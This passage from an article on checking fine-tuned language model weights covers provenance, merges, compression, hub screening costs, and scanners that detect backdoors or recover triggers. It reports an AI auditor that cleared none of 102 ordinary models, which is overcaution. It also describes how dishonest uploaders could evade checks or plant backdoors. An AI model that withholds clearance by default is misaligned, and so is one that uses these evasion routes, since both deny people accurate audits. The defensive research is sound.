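Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose makers had documented the base. It picked the right base from eight candidates for all 13 models they scored, and it matched none of the 107 wrong pairings. The test was small enough that a tool with a false match rate of almost 3% could get the same result by luck. The reference collection held only 37 base models, so a fine-tune of any other base would go unmatched.

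Other methods can provide stronger statistical evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that two independently trained models would look as similar as the pair being tested. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and identified all 69 that were related. One of the fine-tuned models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

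Similarity alone doesn't show which model came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) solve this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose models have only two weights, the parent is at (0, 0), and fine-tuning moved one child to (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the other child is (−1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. The model that gives the lower cosine is the likely parent. If fine-tuning moved both children equally far, the rule works as long as the cosine between their changes is below 0.5.

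In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs. A variant identified the original base model in every family. The evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor. However, Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, so mistakes in those records may explain some of the method's apparent errors and successes.

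A weight check needs the exact version of the base model, which can be harder to identify than the model family. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may report a tie when a fine-tune matches both Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.3. A check can sometimes work even when it subtracts the wrong model. When Hurtado compared a model without refusals to the wrong clean relative, the weight measurement fell from 1.0 to 0.77 but still detected the modification.

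Letting the uploader choose the reference model is far more dangerous, because a dishonest uploader can pick one that makes both of Hurtado's measurements look normal. Hurtado recommends relying on a signature from the base model's publisher or a record of the model's origin that secure hardware has certified.

### Merged, compressed and unexplained models

The subtraction also requires matrices of matching shapes. If someone has added layers to a model or removed parts of it, there may be no direct counterpart to subtract. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that a standard measure of weight similarity almost completely failed to identify a model's origin after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights or structures. Zhu and colleagues used a slower test, which can match up the remaining parts, to trace each layer of a small Llama model to the larger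 model it came from.

A merged model combines the weights of several fine-tunes, so it has more than one parent. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average, so Bin Adil and Aamir can use their samples to calculate each parent's share. For one merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they calculated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. An inspector could then subtract the parents' weighted average instead of a single base model. But the method needs a list of possible parents, and the calculated shares are misleading if the list is incomplete.

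Compressed models are a bigger problem because many people who run models on their own computers use them. Compression rounds the weights, for instance to four bits each. Bin Adil and Aamir can still identify the parent of such a model, but at four bits the rounding errors are about as large as the changes from a light fine-tune, so ΔW may contain more rounding error than training. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes the compressed copy could also add a backdoor, which a check of only the full-size original would miss.

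Running a compressed model can avoid some of this difficulty. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) identifies a model from its internal responses to 250 factual prompts. Four-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85 for similarity with their originals, only slightly above the 0.81 scored by the most similar pair of different models. Eight-bit copies had a safer margin, scoring 0.92.

Word lists also need clean fine-tunes of the same base for comparison. Bulut used 52, all trained with the same settings as the models under review, and didn't test references made in other ways. A hub usually won't know an uploader's settings. Making the references is practical for popular base models. Bulut's workstation made and tested 1,520 small fine-tunes in 38.5 hours. At that rate, 52 would take about 80 minutes. For a base with 8 billion weights, about 30 times as many as Bulut's small models have, the references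 might take computing equal to about 40 hours on that workstation.

After that, each check takes fairly little compute. Lan and colleagues' storage system stores only the differences between similar models and compresses 22.9 GB per second. At that speed, it would process a million 16 GB uploads in about eight days. Splitting each difference into its strongest directions would take longer. Bulut's reviewer then used a median of 8,500 input tokens and 12 seconds per model. At that rate, a million uploads would take about 8.5 billion input tokens.

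The check also needs a brief that states what the fine-tune was for. A company can write its own brief for a supplier, but a hub gets the description from the uploader and can't easily trust it. Bulut's reviewer nearly always accepted a redirect if the brief allowed it, so a dishonest uploader would only need to describe the change as a feature. The hub could instead use a standard brief for every upload, but it would then flag more honest uploaders with unusual purposes.

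### Narrower jobs

The most practical use of a weight check today is confirming a model's declared base. This requires no judgement about whether the model behaves well, and a mismatch is reason to ask the uploader to explain. A weight check could also help settle disputes about copying. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir, who describe the case, consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, and their tool reports only that weights are "statistically consistent" with a particular origin.

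Even this doesn't always require the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often two models give the same outputs, using unrelated models as a control. When Li and colleagues tried a test of this kind on their own collection, it found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

A company that receives regular updates from a supplier could use the weights to look for unannounced changes. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, already shows whether anything is different, but the hash also changes if the same weights are saved in another format. ΔW shows how large a change is and which parts of the model it affects. A full weight check would also suit this case, because the previous version is an exact, known base and the supplier's release notes can serve as a brief.

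Hubs could also use a weight check to choose which models to test more fully. In the example with a million uploads, the 22,828 flagged models include 850 bad ones, while the same number picked at random would include about 23. At ten minutes each, testing only the flagged models would take 159 machine-days instead of 6,944. But an ordinary safety test might pass the backdoored ones again, so the second test should follow up on what the weight check found. For example, if "invalid" stands out in the summary, a tester can look at how the model writes web addresses. Bulut cites a scanner for LoRA models that first scores the directions in the weights against the vocabulary, then runs only the flagged models to search for a trigger.

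### The case for running the model instead

Someone who can run a model may not need to read its weights. Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Computation, not weight access*, using small networks that predict whether a simulated patient will die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. They trained one network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients, and asked GPT-6 Astra to find any group whose predicted risk looked wrong.

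Astra could write and run code, which had access to the weights in three runs and could only query the network for predictions in three others. Astra found the group every time. On a network trained on accurate records, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without them. It also recovered relationships that the researchers had planted in other networks in all 39 attempts, 12 of them without the weights. When it had the weights but couldn't run code, it became unreliable on a network of just 3,457 weights. Liu and Yang conclude that a vendor wouldn't have to disclose its weights for such an audit.

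A simple script also found the group of women farmers in less than a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. The people who wrote the script knew what kind of group to search for, while Astra designed its own search.

These results are good evidence against demanding weights for every audit, but they don't settle whether audits for backdoors need them. A random sample of 100 patients has a 98% chance of including someone from a group that makes up 4% of the population, while a random sample of prompts has almost no chance of including a secret phrase. The largest network tested had only 38,401 weights and 20 inputs, far fewer than any language model.

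But the auditor may not have to guess the phrase. Bulut's output comparison found most of the backdoors without it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make a backdoored model output pieces of the training examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner then searches that text for phrases that affect the model as a trigger would. A partial or garbled trigger often works too, which makes the search easier.

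Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including LoRA fine-tunes, and described its false positive rate as low. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors that produce varied output, such as different kinds of insecure code, are harder to find, and the word lists are also weak against them.

Even an auditor that has the weights and can run the model may not give a useful answer. In a study that Bulut cites, GPT-6 Astra had both and flagged 73% of 114 models with planted backdoors. Of 103 ordinary public models, it flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. An auditor that never clears a model is of little use to a hub or company that must decide whether to accept one.

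Some auditors can't run the model, for instance when an image model might produce child sexual abuse material. Auditors have less reason to avoid running text models, since they can run a safetensors file on an isolated computer, where a backdoored model can do little except write text. Memory may still be a constraint for the largest models, since running one requires enough to hold all its weights, while a script can load and compare two models one matrix at a time.
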